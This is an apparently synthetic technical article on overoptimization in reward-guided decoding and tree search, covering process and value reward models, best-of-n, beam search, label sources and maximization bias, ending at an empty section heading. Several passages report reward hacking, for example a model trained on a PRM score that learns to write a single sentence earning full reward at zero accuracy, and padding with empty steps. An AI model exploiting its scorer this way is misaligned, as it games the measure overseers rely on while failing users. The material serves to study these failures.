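# Overoptimization in tree search and reward-guided decoding with language models

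## How a learned score guides text generation, and what counts as overoptimization

Overoptimization is the loss of quality that occurs when a system optimizes an imperfect measure of quality too strongly. In text generation, the measure is often a separate model trained to score text, and the optimization is a search. A language model writes many candidate pieces of text, the scoring model scores them, and a fixed rule keeps those with the highest scores. Because the scores contain errors, keeping only the highest favours candidates whose scores are too high. With enough candidates, or enough rounds of selection within one answer, further search can make the finished text worse.

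*Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) divides methods that spend extra computing power on an answer into two classes. In internal methods, the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In external methods, a surrounding program samples several attempts and often uses a separate scorer to choose among them. Tree search and reward-guided decoding are external methods, and their reliability is limited by that of the scores that guide them.

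### Tokens, steps and the tree of prefixes

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model uses the prompt and the text written so far to compute a number for every token in its vocabulary, then turns these numbers into probabilities. A decoding program randomly draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Because the draws are random, two runs on the same prompt usually give different answers. The unfinished text is called a prefix, and the model that writes it is called the base model.

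Single tokens are too small a unit for most searches, so work on mathematical reasoning splits solutions into steps, usually a line or a paragraph each. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) ends a step wherever the model leaves a blank line. Any prefix can continue with many next steps, so the possible solutions form a tree. The prompt is the root, every node is a prefix, and every path from the root to a leaf is a finished answer. The tree for a real problem is too large to list in full, so a search works with the few branches that the base model proposes.

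In this invented example of a search tree, a base model must work out the original price of a coat that costs 40 euros after a 20 percent discount. (The answer is 50.) The model has three possible first steps and three possible second steps after each, all equally likely. An imperfect scorer assigns the numbers on the right.

```
A   20% of 40 is 8                        0.70
    A1  so the old price was 48           0.60
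    A2  so the old price was 32           0.50
    A3  so the old price was 8            0.20
B   80% of the old price is 40            0.60
    B1  so the old price was 50           0.90   correct
    B2  so the old price was 32           0.40
    B3  so the old price was 120          0.10
C   four fifths of the old price is 40    0.30
    C1  a fifth is 8, so it was 48        0.95
    C2  a fifth is 10, so it was 50       0.80   correct
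    C3  so the old price was 32           0.30
```

### What a scorer rates

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to rate only finished answers. It can compare B1 with C1, but its score for B alone is unreliable. A process reward model (PRM) rates each step of a solution, usually as the probability that the step is correct. A value model estimates how well a prefix will turn out if the base model finishes it. The value model in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) estimates the probability of reaching a correct answer.

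A PRM and a value model can score the same step differently even when both are perfect. All three first steps in the tree are true statements, so a perfect PRM would give A, B and C the same top score. A perfect value model would give A zero, because none of its continuations is right, and would give B and C one third each. A search guided only by step correctness therefore has no basis for avoiding A.

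Researchers use these names loosely. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, call their scorer a PRM. But it learned from the base model's completions and estimates eventual success, so it is a value model in the sense above. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi define the value of a prefix by whether any continuation reaches a correct solution. Under that definition, B and C would each have a value of 1.

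A PRM also needs a rule for combining the step scores into one score for the whole answer. When Cinquin and colleagues picked the best of eight solutions by the score of the last step, average accuracy was 72.7 percent. The minimum, the average and the product of the step scores did about as well. The sum gave 67.6 percent and the maximum 68.8 percent, both significantly worse.

### When each method calls the scorer

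Repeated sampling draws several finished answers from the base model without scoring them. Best-of-n draws n finished answers independently, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. If three draws from the tree give A2, B1 and C3, best-of-3 returns B1, which is correct, but best-of-n returns C1, which is wrong, whenever the sample includes it. A weighted variant, which Snell and colleagues use, adds up the scores of all samples that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Over the whole tree, the totals are 1.70 for "50" and 1.55 for "48", so here the weighted variant returns the correct answer.

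Beam search calls the scorer before any answer is complete. At each step the base model proposes K candidates, the scorer rates the resulting prefixes, and the program keeps the top b. The base model then writes K/b continuations of each survivor, and the cycle repeats until the solutions end. Run on the small tree, with all three options proposed at every node, it behaves as follows:

- With b = 1 the program keeps A and drops B and C. Both correct answers are now out of reach, and the search returns A1. Discarding every prefix that could still have led to a correct answer is erroneous pruning.
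- With b = 2 it keeps A and B, compares six finished answers and returns B1, which is correct.
- With b = 3 it keeps everything and returns C1, which is wrong.

At first, widening the beam makes up for one scoring error (A is rated too high), but widening it further exposes the search to another (C1 is rated too high). *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) and most other work call b the beam width, though Snell, Lee and colleagues use "beam width" for the number of continuations per surviving prefix.

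*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats best-of-n as beam search of depth one, with a single selection after all the candidates are written. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) notes that the scorer influences the final choice in every method, but in search methods it also influences the search itself. A bad score on a finished answer removes only that candidate, whereas a bad score on B removes B1, B2 and B3 before the base model has written any of them.

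Three further methods vary when and where they score the text. In lookahead search, the base model writes up to k more steps after a candidate step, and the score of the resulting prefix becomes the candidate's rating. With k = 0, this is ordinary beam search.

Monte Carlo tree search grows the tree by repeating four phases: it moves down from the prompt to a promising prefix, adds new steps there, has the base model complete the answer, and uses the answer's score to update the record of every prefix on the path. On the way down, it takes the step a with the highest Q(s,a) + c√(ln N(s) / N(s,a)). Here Q estimates the future reward of taking a at prefix s, N counts earlier visits, and c sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried steps. The notation follows *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

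Token-level guidance applies the learned score at each token instead of each step. For each of k candidate tokens, the program scores the prefix with that token added, multiplies this score by a guidance weight, and adds the result to the base model's own score for the token. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) works this way. In *SyRuP* (2026), a similar recent method, setting the weights to zero restores the base model's unguided output.

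### Three numbers that can part ways

The proxy score is the scorer's output. True quality is what the user wants, such as a correct answer or a response that people prefer. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one generated answer is correct, whether or not the program chooses it. The small tree is simple enough that we can compute all three exactly for best-of-n.

| n | Average proxy score of the chosen answer | Coverage | Accuracy of the chosen answer |
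|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 22% | 22% |
| 4 | 0.83 | 63% | 43% |
| 16 | 0.94 | 98% | 15% |

For n independent draws, coverage is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ (*Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, 2026), where a is the chance that one draw is correct, here 2/9. Coverage can only rise with n. The average proxy score can also only rise, because best-of-n takes the maximum over a growing sample. Accuracy is (8/9)ⁿ − (6/9)ⁿ, which is the chance that C1 is missing from the sample minus the chance that C1, B1 and C2 are all missing. It peaks at n = 4, then falls towards zero because a large sample almost always contains C1.

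The gap is less extreme in measurements on real problems, but it is still large. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. Over the same range, the largest improvement in success rate from majority voting or a reward model was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. At 10,000 samples, more than half of the problems had a correct answer in the pool that the selection rule did not return. Where a proof checker or unit tests can verify every sample, coverage equals the success rate. Elsewhere it is only an upper bound, and high coverage is weak evidence that a user would receive a correct answer.

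Overoptimization occurs when true quality falls as optimization against the proxy score increases. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define it as a regime in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, add a threshold, which is the setting of the method (for instance, the value of n) beyond which the true reward drops below its earlier level while the proxy reward keeps rising. On the small tree, the threshold is n = 4. The familiar pattern is a rise in true reward followed by a fall, but Khalaf and colleagues also allow for steady improvement, a fall followed by a recovery, and an immediate decline. An experiment may therefore miss the turn if it stops at a small n, or the peak if it starts at a large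 n.

Researchers had often noticed the effect before anyone measured it carefully. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, both for best-of-n over whole responses and for reinforcement learning, which retrains the base model to earn higher scores. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and optimized against smaller proxy models. As they optimized further, the gold score first rose and then fell.

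### What "equal budget" can mean

Claims that one method beats another nearly always come with the phrase "at equal budget", but whether a comparison is fair depends on whether the budget counts final answers, steps written or scorer calls. On the small tree, beam search with b = 2 ends with two answers. The base model writes nine steps, three in the first round and six in the second, and the program calls the scorer nine times. Repeated sampling with two answers uses four steps and no scorer calls, while best-of-4 uses eight steps and four calls.

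Yu and colleagues measure the budget in complete answers. In their main comparison, beam search generates eight candidates for each path it keeps, so it writes roughly eight times as many steps as repeated sampling for the same number of answers. This favors search, which strengthens their finding that search eventually does worse. Snell, Lee and colleagues count the candidates the search carries along, and for lookahead they use N × (k + 1) instead of N to include the preview steps. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* counts every sample drawn from the base model, including those the search later discards.

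Counting tokens gives a finer measure of search effort and can substantially change how methods compare. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi report 82 million generated tokens for best-of-8 across their test problems, a little over 200 million for beam search and 894 million for Monte Carlo tree search, although all three reached finished answers at about the same rate.

None of these units includes the scorer's work, which can make up most of the computation in token-level guidance. With 20 candidates at each of 200 tokens, the scorer must produce 4,000 ratings for one answer, whereas best-of-n needs one per answer. If the scorer started from the beginning of the text for each rating, it would process about 400,000 tokens. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* avoids this with a scorer that stores its earlier computations and processes only the new token. Some later scorers rate all candidate tokens in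 one pass, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that papers report four quantities separately: computation by the base model, computation by the scorer, verification, and elapsed time. They approximate each of the first two as twice the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. By this estimate, a scorer as large as the base model doubles the computation if it reads every token once. Comparisons based only on the number of answers leave out this added computation.

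### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A disappointing result from guided search can mean four different things, and they call for different remedies.

| Outcome | Proxy score of the returned text | True quality as search grows | Against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimization | rises | falls | may still be ahead |
| Scaling flaw | no fixed pattern | often still rises | ahead at small budgets, behind at large ones |
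| No return on the cost | flat or rising | flat | level with a cheaper method |
| Degenerate output | falls | falls | behind once guidance is strong |

Overoptimization in the strict sense requires a method's own results to get worse while the proxy score of its answers rises. Snell, Lee and colleagues saw signs of it on the easier problems in MATH, where beam search became less accurate as the budget grew from 4 to 256 generations, while best-of-n did not. To detect overoptimization, an experimenter needs results from at least three budgets, a measure of true quality that does not come from the scorer, and the proxy score of the returned answers. Without the proxy score, the experimenter cannot tell whether the search exploited the scorer or failed to optimize the score.

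Identifying a scaling flaw requires comparing search with repeated sampling as the number of answers grows. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Yu, Li and Wang found that beam search with a PRM was more than 20 percentage points ahead of repeated sampling when each method produced one answer. By the time each produced 16 answers, beam search had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. Its coverage kept growing, but more slowly than that of repeated sampling, so without the comparison it would have looked like a success. Because the experiment measured coverage, the result concerns which correct answers survive pruning. It doesn't show how well a program would choose among the remaining answers. In the same experiments, with b fixed at 8, adding more candidates per step brought no improvement and in some settings lowered coverage, which is closer to overoptimization.

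The third outcome is that search uses more computation without improving accuracy. Across 23 sets of mathematics problems, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi measured average accuracies of 72.7 percent for best-of-8, just under 72 for beam search and 71.2 for Monte Carlo tree search, with no statistically significant difference between them. Beam search generated about 2.5 times as many tokens as best-of-8, and Monte Carlo tree search about 11 times as many. On average, at least one of the eight sampled answers was correct for 79.8 percent of problems, so there was room for improvement that neither search achieved. Because each search was run at essentially one budget, the results show little benefit from the extra computation but cannot show whether accuracy would fall with still more search.

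Degenerate output differs from overoptimization in that the scorer itself would give the result a low score. Best-of-n always returns the highest-scoring sample, so its average proxy score cannot fall as n grows. Methods that act on prefixes can lower the proxy score, because a series of choices that each look good locally may lead to a finished text that scores poorly. The clearest recent numbers come from a related technique for diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) steers these models with a guidance weight but no reward model. At a weight of 4, perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model) was 3.6 to 11.2 times its minimum, and success at the intended target had declined on most tasks. A weight of 0.5 gave more fluent text than no guidance.

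Strange-looking text can result from more than one of these outcomes, so telling them apart requires checking how the scorer rates the finished text. Snell, Lee and colleagues found that heavy search sometimes produced solutions padded with repetitive, nearly empty steps, or solutions only one or two steps long, which they attribute to exploitation of the scorer. If the scorer rates the strange text highly, the scores are wrong. If it rates the text poorly, the search or the guidance weight has pushed the base model off course, and rating finished answers more accurately would not be enough to fix the problem.

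## What step and value models learn, and where their scores are wrong

Many of the errors that search exploits come from training. Nobody can directly measure the quality of an unfinished solution, so developers train scorers on labels that stand in for it. They make these labels in three common ways, and each measures something slightly different.

### Where the labels come from

The most direct way to label steps is to have people do it. For PRM800K, a public dataset of solutions to MATH problems, human annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes such labels as high-quality but slow and costly to collect. Some annotators look only for the first significant error. The instructions in *AutoPRM* (2024) define this as a step whose reasoning is wrong, or one that makes the correct answer impossible to reach unless the step is revised. Steps before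 the error get the label "correct" and later ones "incorrect".

Monte Carlo labeling scores a prefix without a human annotator. A language model completes the prefix k times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) built its training data this way. If m of the k completions succeed, the soft label is the success rate, m/k. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 otherwise.

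To train an outcome-supervised value model, developers sample whole solutions, check each final answer and copy the result to every prefix of that solution. They don't need to sample extra completions from each prefix. If a ten-step solution reaches the right answer, all ten prefixes get the label 1, even if some of them contain a mistake. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) presents this as a way to reuse existing models and datasets.

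A value model can learn from such labels by minimizing the squared error:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ (V_θ(sᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here V_θ(sᵢ) is the scorer's output for prefix sᵢ, yᵢ is the label and N is the number of examples. Suppose completions of a prefix succeed with probability p. If the scorer outputs v, the expected loss is p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v². Its derivative is 2(v − p), so the loss is lowest at v = p. The scorer therefore learns a probability of success, even though each copied outcome label is 0 or 1. Soft Monte Carlo labels have the same expected value but less noise. At p = 0.5, a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the average of eight outcomes has a standard deviation of about 0.18.

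Hard labels instead train a scorer to predict whether at least one sampled completion is correct. With eight completions, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)⁸, where p is the chance that a single completion is correct. That is 57 percent at p = 0.1 and over 99 percent at p = 0.5. A scorer that learns these labels well can separate hopeless prefixes from the rest, but its scores barely differ between prefixes with a fair chance of success and those with a very good one.

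### Correct steps and promising prefixes

The coat problem from the previous section (a coat costs 40 euros after a 20 percent discount, so its original price was 50) shows how far the labels can diverge. The completion counts are invented.

| First step | Correct? | Completions that reach 50 | Human label | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of 40 is 8 | yes | 0 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
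| The old price was 80% of 40, or 32 | no | 6 of 8 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| If p is the old price, p − 0.2p = 40 | yes | 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

The claim that the coat used to cost 32 euros is wrong, but it has a soft label of 0.75 because the base model usually goes on to state that a coat can't have been cheaper before the discount, and starts again. The equation is correct, but its label is only 0.5 because the model makes an algebra mistake half the time. A scorer that learned the soft labels perfectly would therefore rank the wrong step above the equation.

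*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how wrong steps are mislabelled with high scores when the model later corrects itself, and correct steps with low scores when its later reasoning fails. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that mislabelling is especially bad for steps that have a positive label but a very low success rate. Their few successes tend to be incidental, so in training these steps act like wrong steps labelled as correct.

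The score of 0.75 is accurate as a forecast but wrong as a judgment of the step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that a PRM should judge the current step, and that training one on Monte Carlo labels in effect produces a value model.

Correctness is also an imperfect guide for search, as branch A of the coat tree showed. The labelling rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025) allows a step to be "good" even if it leads in the wrong direction, as long as the approach is logical. Zhang and colleagues ran into this limit when they used PRMs to pick the best of eight candidates at every step. With their 72-billion-parameter PRM, this greedy search averaged 66.6 percent, compared with 66.5 percent for best-of-8 with an outcome reward model of the same size. They suggest that value models are better suited to search.

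### Search changes the value of a prefix

A success rate describes a prefix together with whatever model or program continues it. For the base model,

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) V(s, a)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the base model writes step a after prefix s, and V(s, a) is the value once it has done so. Search favours high-scoring steps instead of following these proportions, so V(s) no longer gives the chance of success.

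In the coat tree of the previous section, prefixes B and C both have a value of one third. Suppose a search fully expands one of them and returns the answer with the highest score. From B it always returns B1, which is correct, and from C it always returns C1, which is wrong. The search's chance of success is 1 from B and 0 from C, but even a value model that perfectly predicted the base model's chances would rate the two prefixes equally.

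A similar mismatch arises when one model writes the completions for the labels and another does the search. *SCAN* (2025) attributes wrong Monte Carlo labels mainly to the limitations of the completing model. A weak model will often fail to complete a solution from a correct step, even when a stronger base model could do so easily.

Even so, *OVM* reports that search with its value model generally beat picking among the same number of finished answers with an outcome reward model. The lead shrank as the number of sampled paths grew, and it disappeared at 100 paths with Mistral-7B on GSM8K. This fits the argument above, but it could also mean that both methods were nearing their limits.

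### Which labels teach a scorer to find errors

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared label sources by training PRMs on each. They tested the PRMs with best-of-8 on seven problem sets, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the base model, and on ProcessBench, where a PRM must find the first wrong step in a solution or determine that there is none. A PRM scores high on ProcessBench only if it does well on both flawed and sound solutions.

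| Source of labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Another language model judging each step | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The labels rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Majority voting, which needs no scorer, got 66.2 percent on the best-of-8 problems, higher than any of the three PRMs.

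Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how best-of-8 is scored. Base models often reach the right answer through faulty steps, especially on harder problems. Best-of-8 gives these solutions full credit, so a PRM that correctly marks them down can lose accuracy. The explanation is plausible, though the best-of-8 results differ by only one point. The 16-point gap on ProcessBench is much stronger evidence, and it favours human labels even though the human-labelled dataset is smaller.

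Right answers with faulty steps also make a hard test. On the ProcessBench solutions of this kind, a PRM with Math-Shepherd's labels found the error 3.8 percent of the time, and one with PRM800K's labels 38.2 percent. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which the team trained only on examples where Monte Carlo labels and a language-model judge agreed about the location of the error, managed 53.9 percent. (These are averages over four problem sets, one of which has just seven cases.)

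Some public process reward models (PRMs) may get their best-of-n results mostly by scoring the final answer. For four of them, including Math-Shepherd's PRM and Skywork-PRM-7B, the last step got the lowest score in more than 40 percent of solutions. A search has to prune partial solutions long before they reach a final answer, when PRM scores tend to be less reliable.

### Turning step scores into one number

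Every rule for combining step scores overrates some kind of bad solution. The next table compares a sound solution with three wrong ones, using invented scores. The padded solution has eight true but useless steps scored 0.95 each, an error scored 0.40 and a final step scored 0.85.

| Solution | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.90, 0.80, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 3.50 | 0.875 |
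| Confident ending | 0.90, 0.30, 0.98 | **0.98** | 0.30 | 0.26 | 2.18 | 0.727 |
| Bare answer, no working | 0.88 | 0.88 | **0.88** | **0.88** | 0.88 | 0.880 |
| Padded | ten steps, as above | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.23 | **8.85** | **0.885** |

A sound solution can lose to a flawed one under every common rule for combining step scores into a single score. Using only the last step's score misses an earlier mistake if the ending looks convincing. Taking the minimum favours text that makes few claims a scorer could fault. Multiplying the scores favours skipping steps, because every step that scores below 1 lowers the product. Adding positive scores favours extra steps, even pointless ones, because each step raises the total. Averaging lets high scores on easy steps offset a low score on a bad one.

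Multiplying scores is principled when each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, because the product is then the probability that the whole solution is correct. The product of values has no such meaning. For example, a solution with prefix values of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 is now certain to succeed, but the product is 0.4. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the last score for PRMs with Monte Carlo labels, and the product or minimum for PRMs with labels from people or a language-model judge.

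Their measurements support this only in part. With Math-Shepherd's labels, the last score did better than the product when a 7B base model wrote the solutions (65.4 versus 64.3 percent). With a 72B base model, the product did slightly better (69.5 versus 69.3 percent).

Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, shows that the product favors solutions with missing steps. Zheng took pools of 32 solutions, deleted one step from a solution, rescored it and put the edited version into the pool in place of another solution. This changed the winning solution more often under the product than under the geometric mean, which corrects the product for the number of steps. The difference averaged 9.6 percentage points across seven scorers and two problem sets. It remained after Zheng excluded cases where the replaced solution had been the winner, and in every remaining case where the winner changed, the new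 winner was the edited solution.

This instability did not clearly reduce accuracy. On the original pools for MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, selection with a Qwen PRM was right 372 times with the product and 369 times with the geometric mean. The two rules tied on GSM8K.

Reinforcement learning puts far more optimization pressure on these rules than search does, because it can teach a model to write whatever scores well. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B model on competition problems with a PRM's score as the only reward. With a Qwen PRM and the minimum rule, the model learned to write only one sentence, saying that it would solve the problem step by step. Its reward reached 1.0 while its accuracy fell to zero.

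With a Skywork PRM and the last score, the model wrote elaborate but flawed solutions instead. Its reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 percent. Because the PRM and the rule changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the rule.

*Stop Summation* (2025) found that training a model on summed step rewards led to padding. The model wrote more "thinking" steps, which scored well, and made fewer attempts at the solution. With a different way of crediting steps, it instead put its whole answer into one very long step. Search limits such shortcuts because it can only choose among texts that the base model proposes.

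### The best search method depends on the scorer

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* by Liu and colleagues is the most extensive comparison of PRMs inside search. It combines seven PRMs with base models from 0.5B to 72B parameters, at budgets from 4 to 256, on MATH-500 and problems from the 2024 AIME. The search methods compared are best-of-n, beam search and diverse verifier tree search, which runs separate beam searches on different parts of the tree.

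With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model, search improved considerably with budget when a Skywork or Qwen PRM guided it. With the Math-Shepherd PRM or either of two PRMs from the RLHFlow project, search stayed poor and could do worse than majority voting, and best-of-n usually worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar text, arguing that a PRM trained on one model's solutions misjudges another's, and that relying on it at every step can trap the search in a bad region. That is probably part of the explanation, but the PRMs also differ in their underlying models and in how carefully their makers filtered the labels.

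The base model also mattered. In the study, a problem counts as easy if the base model solves it in at least half of single attempts, and hard if it solves it in fewer than a tenth.

- With base models below 7B, best-of-n was better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones.
- From 7B to 32B, diverse tree search did well on easy and medium problems, and beam search was preferable on hard ones.
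- At 72B, best-of-n was best at every level of difficulty.

Small models seem to need a scorer's help choosing each step, while large models already get most steps right and so have less to gain.

PRMs that were better at judging steps also gave better results overall. This is compatible with the reversal that Zhang and colleagues found, which concerns one-point differences between three label sources. Across the wider range of public PRMs, their Qwen models lead both on ProcessBench and in best-of-8.

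A better scorer also makes the choice of aggregation rule less important. With Skywork-PRM-7B on MATH-500, choosing the highest-scoring solution gave 83.0 percent accuracy when solutions were scored by their minimum step score and 85.8 percent when they were scored by the average, both below majority voting at 86.8 percent. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, every rule Liu and colleagues tried gave between 87.4 and 87.8 percent.

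Their scored examples make the errors concrete:

- One PRM gave 0.53 to a correct step that simplified √242 to 11√2.
- In a problem about a right triangle, a solution used the wrong side in the formula for the sine. The faulty equation scored 0.90 and the wrong final answer 0.99.
- Two solutions to a puzzle about gold coins ended with the same correct answer. A final step of 31 tokens scored 0.68, and one of 283 tokens scored 0.12.

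Liu and colleagues also found PRMs giving low scores to steps other than the one with the decisive error. They picked these cases by hand, so we can't infer from them how common each kind of scoring error is. They note that the same scoring errors appear on MATH, which the PRMs were trained on, and on the unfamiliar AIME problems.

PRMs' length bias also shows up in the total number of tokens used in search. At the same nominal budget, search with one RLHFlow PRM used almost twice as many tokens as search with the other. The PRM that led to longer outputs had been trained on longer solutions, averaging 333 tokens instead of 237. In one problem, the task was to find the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. Search with the PRM that favored shorter outputs used 890 tokens and returned 660, which is wrong. Search with the other PRM used 2,419 tokens and found the correct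 answer, 2220, but the final step scored 0.81 in both solutions.

### Audits with fluent but wrong steps

Audits from 2026 measured how often PRMs accept wrong steps. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested PRMs on PRMBench, a benchmark of solutions with labelled errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95 percent of the correct steps but rejected only 31 percent of the wrong ones. ReasonEval-7B rejected 21 percent of the wrong steps. Agrawal et al. attribute this leniency partly to the training data, since 73.1 percent of the steps in PRM800K are correct, although only 14.2 percent of the full solutions are.

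The 31 percent shouldn't be read as a general rate. Wu reports that language models generated PRMBench's errors by altering solutions, and that people then checked them. Zhang and colleagues report that, on ProcessBench, the same PRM located the first error in 55 to 72 percent of flawed solutions, depending on the problem set.

Some PRMs instead lean towards rejection. In the PRMBench results, GenPRM-7B accepted 52 percent of correct steps and rejected 74 percent of wrong ones. *MedPRMBench* (2026) found the same tendency in a medical PRM, Med-PRM-Reward, which accepted 40 percent of the correct steps in flawed solutions and rejected 84 percent of the wrong ones.

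Tiwari and colleagues tested fluency more directly by editing solutions or their questions and measuring how the scores changed. Rewording a solution, or making it longer or shorter, changed the score by at most 0.04 on average. Changing the numbers in the question, so that the solution no longer matched it, cut the Qwen PRM's score by 0.85 on average and Skywork-PRM-7B's by 0.45. Inserting an unfounded assumption cut the scores by 0.78 and 0.15, respectively.

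Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. That concern is reasonable for Skywork's PRM, but the conclusion is too strong for Qwen's, which reacted sharply to two kinds of corruption, though it still missed some cases of each. When they removed the question, the Qwen PRM's score fell by only 0.07, which suggests that it often checks whether steps follow from one another without checking that they answer the question.

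Agrawal and colleagues also work out what leniency costs in best-of-n. Suppose a scorer simply accepts or rejects each answer. A share p of the answers is correct, and the scorer accepts every correct answer along with a share α of the wrong ones. As n grows, the accuracy of the chosen answer approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.5 and α = 0.69, the limit on accuracy is 59 percent, however many answers the base model writes. If the scorer instead rejects every wrong answer and some correct ones, accuracy still approaches 100 percent, but more slowly. The paper concludes that developers should worry mainly about false acceptances.

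That advice holds less well for tree search, because beam search cannot recover a partial answer it wrongly prunes. Best-of-n can draw another complete answer after a wrong rejection. Even there, though, false rejections lower the limit for a scorer that also accepts wrong answers, because they shrink the share of accepted answers that are correct.

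## Why repeated selection magnifies scoring errors

Search can go wrong even when the scorer's errors average to zero. The highest of several noisy scores often belongs to a candidate whose error happened to be positive, so the winning score tends to be too high. This effect is called maximization bias, or the optimizer's curse.

### The highest score is usually too high

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates the bias with options whose true values are all zero. Each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, so every estimate is right on average. But the highest of two estimates averages 0.56, the highest of three 0.85 and the highest of ten 1.54.

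The growth slows as options are added. For n such estimates, the expected maximum is at most √(2 log n), with a natural logarithm, and it approaches this bound as n increases. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical result to analyze best-of-n. The bound is loose for small pools. At n = 10, it is 2.15, while the true expected maximum is 1.54.

The bias doesn't depend on normal errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof for any unbiased estimates. Let i* be the option with the highest estimate e, and i′ the option with the highest true value v. Then

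e(i*) − v(i*) ≥ e(i*) − v(i′) ≥ e(i′) − v(i′)

The first inequality holds because no true value exceeds v(i′), and the second because no estimate exceeds e(i*). The last expression averages zero because i′ does not depend on the estimates. The winner's overestimate on the left therefore averages zero or more.

An inflated score doesn't imply a bad choice. When three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1 and the errors are as before, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 on average. The best option still wins 73 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a random pick. (The 2006 paper put the overestimate at 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction fixed.)

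*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives formulas for how much of the winner's lead is real. If true quality and scoring error are independent and normal, with variances σ_v² and σ_e², then on average a fraction

h² = σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²)

of the winner's lead over the pool is real quality, and the rest is error. When both variances are 1, the best of ten scores 2.18 above the pool's average, and half of that lead is real. A larger pool increases both halves. Under these assumptions, maximization bias makes the score a poor forecast of quality, but selecting the highest score still improves the result.

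### A predicted limit on beam width

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, by Dalal and colleagues, uses the bias to predict how wide a beam should be. Their model pools one correct candidate with n − 1 wrong ones. The wrong candidates have an average score of μ, the correct one has an expected score of μ + Δ, and every score has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ.

The correct candidate is a single draw, so selection does nothing to inflate its expected score. The best wrong candidate is the maximum of n − 1 draws, so its expected score is about μ + σ√(2 log(n − 1)). Subtracting this from μ + Δ leaves an effective gap of

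Δ_eff = Δ − σ√(2 log(n − 1))

The gap reaches zero when the pool size is

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

Dalal and colleagues treat n̂ as the largest useful pool size. In their experiments, beam search with width k generates k continuations of each of k prefixes, so the pool has k² candidates and the largest useful width is √n̂, rounded down.

| Δ/σ | Predicted useful pool n̂ | Predicted useful width |
|---|---|---|
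| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

Because n̂ grows exponentially, a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider beam. The exact numbers are less reliable, since √(2 log m) overstates the maximum of m draws in small pools. At Δ/σ = 2, the best wrong candidate matches the correct one's score on average only when there are about 27 wrong candidates, so the pool size is 28 rather than the estimated 8.4.

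### What the experiment found

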